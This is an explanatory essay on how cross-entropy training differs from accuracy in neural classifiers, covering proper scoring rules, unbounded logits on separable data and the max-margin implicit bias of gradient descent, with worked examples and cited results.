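# What cross-entropy training favours beyond accuracy, and whether training pursues the loss itself

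## Accuracy, cross-entropy and the gap between them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or predict which word comes next in a sentence. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples on which its top-ranked class is the labelled one. But they train most neural network classifiers to lower cross-entropy, a smooth quantity that depends on how much probability the model gives to the labelled class. This works because a model with very low cross-entropy also has high accuracy. However, two models with the same accuracy can differ in cross-entropy, and sometimes the more accurate of two models has the higher cross-entropy.

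### Logits, softmax and the loss

A neural classifier computes a raw score for each class, called its logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the example of a picture that might show a cat, a chicken or a dog. The logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

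Accuracy depends only on whether the top class matches the label. Its complement, the 0–1 loss, is the share of examples that the model gets wrong. Cross-entropy, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class, averaged over the examples. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss on an example approaches zero as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

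### Why accuracy gives training nothing to follow

Training a network means adjusting its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The standard method is gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, it estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and repeats the step many times.

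Gradient descent can't maximize accuracy directly, because accuracy's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Changing one weight by a millionth shifts the logits slightly but almost never changes the top-ranked class, so accuracy stays the same. At the rare points where an example flips from wrong to right, accuracy jumps and has no gradient. Cho (2025), in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, calls the 0–1 loss perhaps the most obvious choice for a classifier but sets it aside because, without a useful gradient, one can only try many settings of the weights and keep the best, which is hopeless at scale. Minimizing the 0–1 loss is also NP-hard in general, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

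Training instead minimizes a surrogate loss, which stands in for accuracy because accuracy cannot be trained on directly. Cross-entropy is a convenient surrogate because its gradient with respect to the logits is simply the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, where the target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. For the chicken picture, that gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). A descent step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so it raises the chicken's logit and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave that class. The chain rule then gives the gradient for every weight in the network. Softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so in exact arithmetic the gradient with respect to the logits is never zero, even for an example that the model already classifies correctly.

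### The loss as a function of the margin

All of this fits into one number per example. Write z for the labelled class's logit and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The probability of the labelled class is then

p = e^z / (e^z + S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = z − log S.

The quantity m is the margin, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen define it in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026): the labelled class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the others. Taking minus the logarithm of p gives the loss on the example,

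loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, however large m gets. Its slope is −(1 − p), so the size of an example's gradient with respect to m equals the probability that the model does not assign to the label.

With two classes, S contains a single term and m is simply the difference between the two logits. A positive margin then means a correct answer and a negative one a mistake. With more classes this breaks down on one side. A positive margin still guarantees a correct answer, since it means that the labelled class has more than half the probability. But an example can be right while m is negative. Take logits (0.5, 0, 0) with class 1 correct: class 1 ranks top with a probability of 0.45, yet the log-sum-exp of the two zeros is log 2, or 0.69, so m is about −0.19. Among a thousand classes, the winner may hold barely more than a thousandth of the probability,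 at a margin near −6.9. (Some texts, Dive into Deep Learning among them, subtract only the highest rival logit. That version does change sign exactly where the answer becomes wrong, but the loss is no longer a function of it alone.)

### What the surrogate guarantees

Low cross-entropy guarantees high accuracy. When the model is wrong, the labelled class has at most half the probability, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.693. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the mean loss divided by 0.693. For example, a mean loss of 0.07 limits the error rate to about 10%. If the mean loss is above 0.693, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the error rate.

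There are also guarantees about the optimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates an earlier theorem that, for two classes, minimizing a convex loss of the margin also minimizes the error rate, whatever the data, if and only if the loss has a negative slope at a margin of zero. Cross-entropy meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2. For any number of classes, according to *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023), a classifier that comes close to the lowest possible cross-entropy also comes close to the lowest possible 0–1 loss, provided the search covers essentially every function. Real networks are a narrower family. The bounds in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) cover such families, but they include an extra term that depends on the family and the loss and is in general not zero. These results are of little use for comparing two models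 that are both far from the optimum, as in most comparisons.

Other surrogate losses can yield higher accuracy than cross-entropy. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained image classifiers with nine losses on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Plain cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy, at 77.0%, but the best alternatives reached only 77.9%.

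Some surrogates give no gradient on examples the model already gets right. The perceptron loss, which dates from the 1950s, is zero on every correctly classified example, and the hinge loss becomes zero once the labelled class leads by a set amount. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (Gomez, Wang and Tang, 2026) tries to approximate the 0–1 loss more closely. Its method moves the scores for a batch towards 0 or 1 while keeping their sum equal to the expected number of positives, then applies squared error. A score at 0 or 1 receives no gradient. So a smooth or nearly smooth substitute for accuracy need not keep increasing the labelled class's lead without limit, as cross-entropy does.

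Accuracy of a slightly different sort can serve as a training target directly. Suppose the model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities instead of always giving the top class. Its expected accuracy on an example is then just p, which varies smoothly with the weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this to cross-entropy through a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

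The first term is expected accuracy, up to a constant, which reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards normally optimizes. Cross-entropy also includes the later terms, and the k-th term depends on the chance that k independent attempts all fail. The two objectives differ most where success is rare. At p = 0.01 the slope of log p is a hundred times that of p, while near p = 1 the slopes are almost the same. Unlike ordinary top-class accuracy, sampled accuracy also rises as the model grows more confident on examples it already ranks correctly.

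### Two worked examples

On a three-class example where class 1 is correct, a model with logits (2, 0, 0) and a model with logits (4, 0, 0) are equally accurate, but the second, more confident model has a much lower cross-entropy loss. The first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.787, for a loss of about 0.240, and the second gives it 0.965, for a loss of about 0.036.

The two measures can also disagree outright. Let two models classify the same ten examples, each with two possible classes.

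| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9, each with probability 0.99 | 6, each with probability 0.6 |
| Wrong answers | 1, with 0.0001 on the true label | 4, each with 0.45 on the true label |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Mean cross-entropy | about 0.93 | about 0.63 |

Cross-entropy ranks B above A. A's single mistake accounts for 9.21 of its total loss of 9.30, because A gave the true label a probability of only 0.0001. If A had given it 0.003, A would have ranked above B. Whether this is a defect in the loss depends on what one wants from the probabilities, since anyone who bet money at A's odds would have lost badly on the tenth example.

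Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, put such reversals into a formula. (Perplexity, the usual yardstick for language models, is e raised to the cross-entropy, so it ranks models identically.) They consider a two-class model that has accuracy a and always gives its chosen class the same probability c. Its loss is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

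Setting the losses of two such models equal gives the accuracy that the more confident model needs to match the less confident one, which can be much higher. A model that guesses at random with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.71, and a model with 90% confidence needs an accuracy of about 72% to match it. Higher confidence can also outweigh a drop in accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with 60% confidence would lower its loss if its confidence rose to 80%, even if its accuracy fell to 77%.

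Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths seen in training, up to 16 bits, lower loss went closely with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. This is one toy task, but the pattern is plausible, because a model that has become justifiably confident on familiar inputs stays confident on unfamiliar ones, where each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

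The same gap matters when practitioners choose which saved copy of a network to keep. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared selection by loss with selection by the target measure, such as accuracy, on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When training ran to its planned end, selecting by the target measure often worked as well as selecting by a loss, or better. When the same criterion also determined when to stop training, selecting by the target measure could do worse. This is roughly what one would expect, because a measure that changes in steps can stay flat for a while even as the model improves.

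### Surplus preference and surplus pressure

A surplus preference means only that the loss ranks one model above another when accuracy ranks them as equal or in the opposite order. It is a property of the loss function, so it can be calculated without training anything, as in the examples above. A surplus pressure, by contrast, is a push that training exerts on the model because of the loss and that accuracy would not require. It depends on the network, the data, the optimizer and when training stops.

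Models A and B show how much the ranking of models by loss can differ from the direction in which training pushes. B has a lower loss than A, but gradient descent takes small steps from one starting model without comparing the two. Starting from A, the push on each correct example has a strength of 0.01 and the push on the mistake has a strength of almost 1. Over nine tenths of the total therefore goes towards correcting the mistake, which would also improve accuracy, and nothing in the gradient points towards B. Starting from B, the surplus pressure is large. The six correct examples each receive a push of 0.4 and the four mistakes 0.55 each, so slightly more than half of the total falls on examples that B already classifies correctly. These figures describe the push on the logits; the effect on the network is harder to work out because examples share weights. The loss can also favour a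 change that training exerts no pressure towards. For example, a network whose design fixes the overall size of its logits cannot move from (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0), however much that would lower the loss.

So if the cross-entropy formula favours some property, that is at most a reason to check whether training pushes models toward it. Developers use cross-entropy as a stand-in for accuracy, which they cannot train on directly. Yet training continues to raise confidence and widen margins on examples the model already classifies correctly. The question is whether this shows that training pursues cross-entropy itself rather than accuracy. This question is about the training process, not about whether a trained model has goals of its own.

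## What cross-entropy rewards when labels are uncertain

In many classification tasks, the input does not determine the label. Two patients can have the same test results although only one of them is ill, and the words "she ordered a" can continue with "coffee" or "taxi". No model can reach 100% accuracy on such tasks, and a model gets as close as possible by ranking the most frequent label for each input first. To reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, it must also give each label a probability equal to its frequency for that input.

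### The best report is the true probability

Take two classes, positive and negative, and an input whose label is positive with probability η. The model gives the positive class a probability q. Its loss is −log q if the label is positive and −log(1 − q) if it is negative, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q),

with the derivative

L′(q) = −η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (q − η) / (q(1 − q)).

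The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the expected loss falls while q is below η, rises once q is above it, and has its only minimum at q = η. Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 0–1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 1/2 the report falls. If η is 0.9, reports of 0.51, 0.9 and 0.999 all have an expected error rate of 10%. Their expected cross-entropies are about 0.68, 0.33 and 0.69, so the overconfident report of 0.999 does slightly worse than the underconfident 0.51.

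Let z be the positive class's logit minus the negative class's. The expected loss is lowest when z equals the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), which is about 2.2 for η = 0.9 and finite unless η is exactly 0 or 1. The slope of the expected loss with respect to z is q − η. If nine of ten examples are positive and q = 0.9, each positive example pushes z up with a strength of 0.1, the negative example pushes it down with a strength of 0.9, and the pushes cancel.

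The same holds for any number of classes. According to *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020), expected cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of η_j log(η_j/q_j), where η_j is the true probability of class j and q_j is the reported one. The divergence is zero when the reported probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise.

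Some natural-looking losses are not proper. In *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) applies the absolute difference between belief and truth to a draw from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Giving each colour a probability of 1/3 produces a total error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. Giving each colour a probability of zero produces a total error of only 1, although one of the colours is certain to appear. Focal loss, a modification of cross-entropy, is not proper either. Sampled accuracy, the expected accuracy of a model that draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, is also not proper. For two classes it equals ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q), which is a straight line in q, so it favours complete certainty even when labels are uncertain. At η = 0.9 the best report is 1, whereas under cross-entropy it is 0.9.

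### Cross-entropy as a total over many decisions

The probabilities themselves matter, and not just their ranking, when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In Levinstein's main example, Alice must decide whether to take an umbrella. Compared with the better choice, she is 2 units worse off if she carries it on a dry day and 3 units worse off if she goes without it in the rain. Dividing by the total of 5 gives penalties of 2/5 for a false alarm and 3/5 for a miss. She should take the umbrella exactly when the probability of rain is above 2/5.

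In general, let the penalty be c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, with c between 0 and 1. The expected penalty is (1 − η)c for acting and η(1 − c) for not acting, so acting is better when η is above the cutoff c.

Now hold the report q fixed and let the cutoff vary. If the label is positive, a person who relies on q makes a mistake at every cutoff above q, at a cost of 1 − c. If the label is negative, the mistakes occur at every cutoff below q, at a cost of c. Give each cutoff a weight w(c) and add up the costs:

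- positive label: ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc
- negative label: ∫ from 0 to q of c w(c) dc

With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integrand simplifies to 1/c and its integral is −log q. The second integrand simplifies to 1/(1 − c) and its integral is −log(1 − q). These are the two cases of the cross-entropy loss.

Any non-negative weights produce a proper loss, because reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss at every cutoff and so minimizes the total. Conversely, apart from some degenerate cases, every proper loss for two classes is a weighted total of this kind. This is the Schervish representation, named after the statistician who set it out in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), though *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) traces the idea to work from 1966. It expresses accuracy, cross-entropy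 and the Brier score in the same form, where the Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

| Loss | Weight on cutoff c | Loss if the label is positive | Loss if the label is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 2, all of it at c = 1/2 | 1 if q is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 if q is above 1/2, otherwise 0 |
| Brier score | 2 at every cutoff | (1 − q)² | q² |
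| Cross-entropy | 1/(c(1 − c)) | −log q | −log(1 − q) |

Accuracy therefore measures performance on one kind of decision, in which a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues object in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) that such decisions are rare in practice. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a miss can lead to death and a false alarm to unnecessary treatment with lasting side effects.

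A simulation in *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that forecasts with the same accuracy at a cutoff of 1/2 can perform differently at other cutoffs. Two sources with independent evidence each gave a probability for the same yes/no question, and the researchers compared formulas for combining the two numbers. Multiplying the odds recovered the true probability, while averaging gave a less extreme number on the same side of 1/2. The formulas therefore led to the same decisions and the same decision loss at a cutoff of 1/2. At a cutoff of 0.2, averaging and a related geometric formula had higher losses (0.182 against a minimum of 0.165, for example). When the researchers summed the extra decision loss from averaging across all cutoffs, using the cross-entropy weights, the total matched its excess cross-entropy to four decimal places.

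### Rare, confident errors

Cross-entropy puts a weight of 4 on the cutoff 1/2, about 101 on the cutoff 0.01 and about 1,001 on 0.001. Flores and colleagues note that the weight is uniform on the log-odds scale. The range of cutoffs from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore has about as much weight as the range from 0.5 to 0.91. Under the Brier score, the first range has about a forty-fifth as much weight as the second.

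These weights explain why confident errors raise the loss so much. Each time the probability of the true label falls by a factor of ten, the loss on that example rises by 2.30, however small the probability already is. The Brier score on an example is at most 1, and it therefore favours A over B in the worked example above, reversing the cross-entropy ranking. The mean Brier score is about 0.10 for A, despite its one very confident mistake, and 0.22 for B. If the true label on A's mistake was positive, B's lead in cross-entropy depends on cutoffs below about 0.003, which apply to decisions where a miss does over 300 times as much harm as a false alarm. Whether B is the better model depends on whether it will be used for such decisions.

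Similar reversals occur with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a slightly lower error rate than one from Trinity College Dublin and a better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193). But its cross-entropy was infinite, which can happen only if a forecast gives a probability of zero to something that then occurs. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that cross-entropy treats such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". A neural classifier's loss normally stays finite because softmax avoids exact zeros.

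Levinstein reads the weight on a cutoff as the chance of facing that decision multiplied by what is at stake. The cross-entropy weights add up to infinity, so they can't exactly match the decisions of anyone whose expected stakes are finite. In his example of a house fire, the difference between a probability of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 affects how much insurance is worth buying, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly affects anything. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, likewise consider the full range of cutoffs too broad for medicine. They propose a clipped cross-entropy that covers only a range set by plausible bounds on how common the condition is.

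### The maximum-likelihood reading

Statisticians derive cross-entropy from likelihood, without reference to accuracy. The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to all the observed labels together. If the examples are independent, this is the product of the probabilities it gives to each label. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by minus the number of examples gives the mean cross-entropy, so the model with the lowest cross-entropy on the training set has the maximum likelihood. The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class model whose logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, note that statisticians have relied on likelihood theory for this model for decades.

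On this reading, training is a way of estimating probabilities, and accuracy is a by-product. For two classes, the excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess cross-entropy, which is a numerical form of the guarantee described earlier (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*). A model within 0.005 of the lowest possible cross-entropy is therefore within 10 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate. No such bound holds in the other direction, since a model can rank every class correctly and still assign badly wrong probabilities.

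The maximum-likelihood reading is a serious objection to the claim that cross-entropy merely stands in for accuracy, but its strength depends on what the developers want. Good probabilities matter for weather forecasts and for language models that sample each word from them, but not for sorting photographs by their top-ranked class. In research, accuracy is the more common measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues had a language model classify the evaluation metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for two-class models at two of the conferences, where it appeared in more than half of the papers. Under 5% used cross-entropy for evaluation. So for many researchers cross-entropy probably stands in for accuracy. But rewarding correct probabilities is a coherent aim that the same researchers might well endorse, so it is weak evidence that training departs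 from what they want.

### Where unbounded logits come from

If η is 0.9, the expected loss is lowest at a logit of about 2.2, so a preference for correct probabilities does not explain logits that grow without limit. They grow because training minimizes the average loss on a finite set of examples, each with a hard label, which gives one class a target of 1 and the others 0. If the same input appears ten times with nine positive labels, the model has to give all ten copies the same logit, and the best value is still about 2.2. But inputs such as photographs seldom repeat exactly, so a sufficiently flexible model can fit each one separately, and the loss on a single positive example keeps falling as its logit rises.

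According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), logistic regression has finite maximum-likelihood weights if and only if no flat boundary separates the two classes in the training data. Candès and Sur proved that, with normally distributed features and a large data set, the weights switch abruptly from finite to infinite at a certain ratio of features to examples. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) reports that this ratio is 1/2 when the labels are unrelated to the features. Suppose someone labels 1,000 examples by flipping a coin. With 400 features, the best weights are almost certainly finite, but with 600, a boundary almost certainly separates the classes and the best weights are infinite, even though the correct logit for every input is zero.

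Wu and colleagues studied gradient descent on noisy labels that follow a logistic model, so that the true weights minimize both the expected cross-entropy and the expected error rate. If there are at least as many features as examples, the training data are almost surely separable, and continued training increases the margins and the weights without limit. The expected cross-entropy on new examples then also grows without limit, and the probabilities stay wrong by an amount that does not shrink with more data. If training stops at the right time, the expected loss instead approaches its minimum as the data set grows. In their simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the excess loss and excess error rate on new data were both small at a suitable stopping point, and both rose once the model fitted every training label. The stopping time in their theorem depends on the true weights,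 which are unknown in practice, so a practitioner would have to choose when to stop by checking held-out examples.

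## Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging margins

When a model can classify every training example correctly, no finite weights minimize cross-entropy, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the margins for as long as it runs. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that in a linear model with two classes, the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Their direction slowly approaches the one that puts the decision boundary farthest from the closest examples.

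### No finite minimum

The model is logistic regression, so the logit for an input x is the weighted sum w·x, and the model predicts the positive class when it is above zero. If one flips the sign of every feature in the negative examples, each example's margin becomes w·x whatever its label, and a correct answer means a positive margin. The training loss is then

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−w·xₙ)),

summed over the training examples. The data are separable if some vector w* gives every example a positive margin. Doubling w* doubles all the margins and lowers the loss on every example, so w* itself is not a minimum.

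That leaves open whether gradient descent could get stuck at some other point. The proof by Soudry and colleagues rules this out in one line. Take any finite weights w and multiply the gradient of the loss by w*:

w*·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ) (w*·xₙ),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss on a single example. The slope is always negative and w*·xₙ is always positive, so every term is negative and the sum cannot be zero. The gradient is therefore not zero either. But gradient descent with a small enough step size does drive the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero. It can do so here only if every slope shrinks to zero, which requires every margin to grow without limit. The loss then approaches zero and the length of w goes to infinity. Training accuracy, by contrast, reaches 100% at finite weights and has nothing further to gain.

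### How the closest examples come to set the direction

The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes the weights after t steps:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded. The result holds from any starting point and for any sufficiently small fixed step size.

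The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, which the hard-margin support vector machine computes directly. The normalized margin is the smallest margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Among weight vectors whose smallest margin is 1, the shortest has the largest normalized margin, 1/‖ŵ‖. For a linear model, this is the distance from the boundary to the closest example.

That distance matters because of the exponential tail of the loss, although it does not appear in the formula for cross-entropy. Once an example's margin m is large, the slope of its loss has a size of about e^(−m), so the example pushes the weights in the direction of its own features with about that strength. Suppose the weights keep growing in a fixed direction, so that all margins grow in proportion. An example with twice the margin of the closest one pushes about 150 times more weakly than the closest one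 when their margins are 10 and 5, and about 22,000 times more weakly when they are 20 and 10. Eventually only the closest examples, the support vectors, have any noticeable influence on the gradient.

From then on, each step adds a combination of support vectors, with no negative coefficients, to the weights. The weights grow without limit, so their earlier contents become negligible and their direction also becomes such a combination. If the weights are rescaled so that the support vectors have a margin of exactly 1 and all other examples have more, they satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum, for the problem that defines ŵ. Because that problem is convex, only ŵ satisfies them.

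The logarithmic growth follows from the same tail. When the closest margin is log t, the push from a support vector is e^(−log t), or 1/t, which matches the rate at which log t grows, about 1/t per step. This is only a sketch, since it assumes that the direction of the weights settles. The full proof establishes this and bounds the leftover terms.

### A two-dimensional example

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 16 points in the plane. The support vectors are two positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) and two negative examples at (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The other 12 points are random and lie farther from the boundary.

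After the sign flip, each negative support vector coincides with a positive one, so a weight vector (a, b) must satisfy only two conditions: 0.5a + 1.5b ≥ 1 and 1.5a + 0.5b ≥ 1. The shortest solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives all four support vectors a margin of exactly 1. It equals a quarter of (0.5, 1.5) plus a quarter of (1.5, 0.5), so it is a combination of support vectors, as the proof requires. Its length is about 0.71, so the largest possible normalized margin is about 1.41.

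According to the theorem, the closest margins therefore grow like log t. With the four support vectors alone, weights that start at zero and the step-size rule that Soudry and colleagues used, the growth has a simple formula. If one treats training as continuous, the margin m after t steps satisfies

m + e^m = t + 1.

The model classifies all four points correctly from the first step, but the margin keeps growing, from about 6.9 after a thousand steps to about 13.8 after a million. Over the same period, the mean loss falls from about a thousandth to about a millionth.

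### Scale and direction

Accuracy can change when the weights rotate, but not when they only grow. The weights (1, 0) also classify the four support vectors correctly, with margins of 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these weights by ten reduces the loss on the closest examples from 0.47 to 0.007 but leaves the classification of every input unchanged, because the sign of w·x does not depend on the length of w. Rotating the weights to (0.5, 0.5) moves the boundary, which changes the classification of a new input at (−0.2, 1) from negative to positive and raises the normalized margin from 0.5 to 1.41.

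Gradient descent changes the scale and direction of the weights together. When the weights are (1, 0), the examples at (0.5, 1.5) contribute about twice as much to the gradient as those at (1.5, 0.5). When the weights are (10, 0), they contribute about 22,000 times as much, so the next step points almost exactly along (0.5, 1.5). That step raises the second weight three times as much as the first, which tilts the weights towards the diagonal.

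The loss can get low without this rotation, because the weights (s, 0) also bring the loss on these four points arbitrarily close to zero if s is large enough. But the diagonal does better among weights of equal length. At length 10, the loss on the closest example is about 0.007 for (10, 0) and less than a millionth for (7.07, 7.07).

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge*, split the weights into a part along ŵ and a part perpendicular to it. Under mild conditions on the data, the part along ŵ grows like log t, while the perpendicular part stays bounded and converges to a fixed vector. Late in training, the direction of the weights therefore changes mainly because the part along ŵ keeps growing while the perpendicular part has nearly stopped changing. The result holds for any constant step size, even one so large that the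 loss goes up and down during training.

Growth in scale is the clearest case of surplus pressure, since it changes no answer on any input. Rotation is harder to classify. It can't improve training accuracy, which is already 100%, but it can change answers on new inputs, and there is reason to expect the change to help. When a linear model has more features than training examples, infinitely many directions can fit the training data, and some of them do badly on new data. Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that a large margin guarantees a limit on the error rate on new data, so the drift towards ŵ can explain why training ends in one of the better directions. For nonlinear networks, it is unclear whether such guarantees are tight enough to explain much. A larger margin also doesn't always help. In the noisy-label simulation by Wu, Bartlett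 and colleagues described above, the error rate on new data rose once the model fitted every training label.

### How fast the margin improves

The loss falls roughly as 1/t. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short derivation for the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. Scale the inputs so that none is longer than 1, and let γ be the best normalized margin. The length of the gradient then lies between γL and L. In continuous time the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the rate lies between γ²L² and L². Integrating gives

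1/(1/L₀ + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L₀ + γ²t),

where L₀ is the loss at the start.

The normalized margin approaches its best value much more slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the gap between the two shrinks as 1/log t, and that this rate is tight, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. A run that has taken a thousand steps needs a million in total to halve its gap and a trillion to halve it again, and by then the loss is around 10⁻¹².

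These results describe the very long run, but a rough alignment with ŵ can come much sooner. In Bao's simulations on two small data sets, the direction came close to ŵ early and changed little afterwards, while the length of the weights kept growing. His theorem guarantees alignment (the cosine of the angle between w and ŵ) only up to roughly √γ, which for γ = 0.04 is 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees. Vardi cites a more reassuring result by Shamir that, long before the direction converges, the model already has a large enough margin on a large enough share of the examples to do well on new data.

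### Rising validation loss and falling error

Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a deep network. They trained a convolutional network, with no penalty on large weights, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
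|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grew roughly logarithmically. It rose by 6.7 while the number of epochs rose eightfold, from 50 to 400, and by another 7.2 over the tenfold increase from 400 to 4,000. Meanwhile the validation loss more than doubled, although the validation error fell by more than a quarter.

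Growth in scale explains how both can happen. Doubling the logits raises a two-class example's margin from 2 to 4 and reduces its loss from 0.13 to 0.02. For a misclassified example, it moves the margin from −2 to −4 and raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. This increase is over 17 times as large as the decrease on the correct answer. If all examples had one of these two margins, doubling the logits would raise the mean loss whenever more than about 5% of the answers were wrong. As the scale grows further, the loss on correct answers can barely fall, while the loss on each mistake grows in proportion to the scale. In the linear case, Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example.

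The table fits this account. If the mistakes accounted for all of the validation loss, their average loss would have been 4.2 at epoch 50 and 13.3 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13.3 corresponds to a probability of less than two in a million for the true label. So the network made fewer mistakes by epoch 4,000, but it was far more confident in them.

Soudry and colleagues conclude that practitioners should use validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training, because the rising loss reflects larger weights, not a worse model. That is right if only the answers matter, but the model's stated probabilities do get worse, as the later section on overconfidence describes.

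The run is weaker evidence that extra margin improves accuracy. Most of the fall in validation error came while the network was still making training errors. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, when the training error was already 0.07% or less, the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. In a single run, a difference that small could easily have another cause. Over the same period, the validation loss rose by half.

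### Which losses have this effect

The proof that margins grow without limit uses only the fact that the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it would also work for a loss with a much heavier tail. The direction of the weights, however, depends on how quickly the slope of the loss shrinks at large margins.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under some technical conditions, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin separator if the loss's slope shrinks faster than every power of the margin. Cross-entropy meets this condition, and so do some losses with tails heavier than exponential. If the slope shrinks only like a power of the margin, gradient descent does not in general reach that separator, because more distant examples keep influencing the direction of the weights. For instance, if the slope is 1/m³, where m is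 the margin, an example with twice the smallest margin counts one eighth as much in the gradient as the closest example, however large the weights become.

The hinge loss gives no gradient once the margin passes a set value, so gradient descent typically stops at finite weights that depend on the initial weights.

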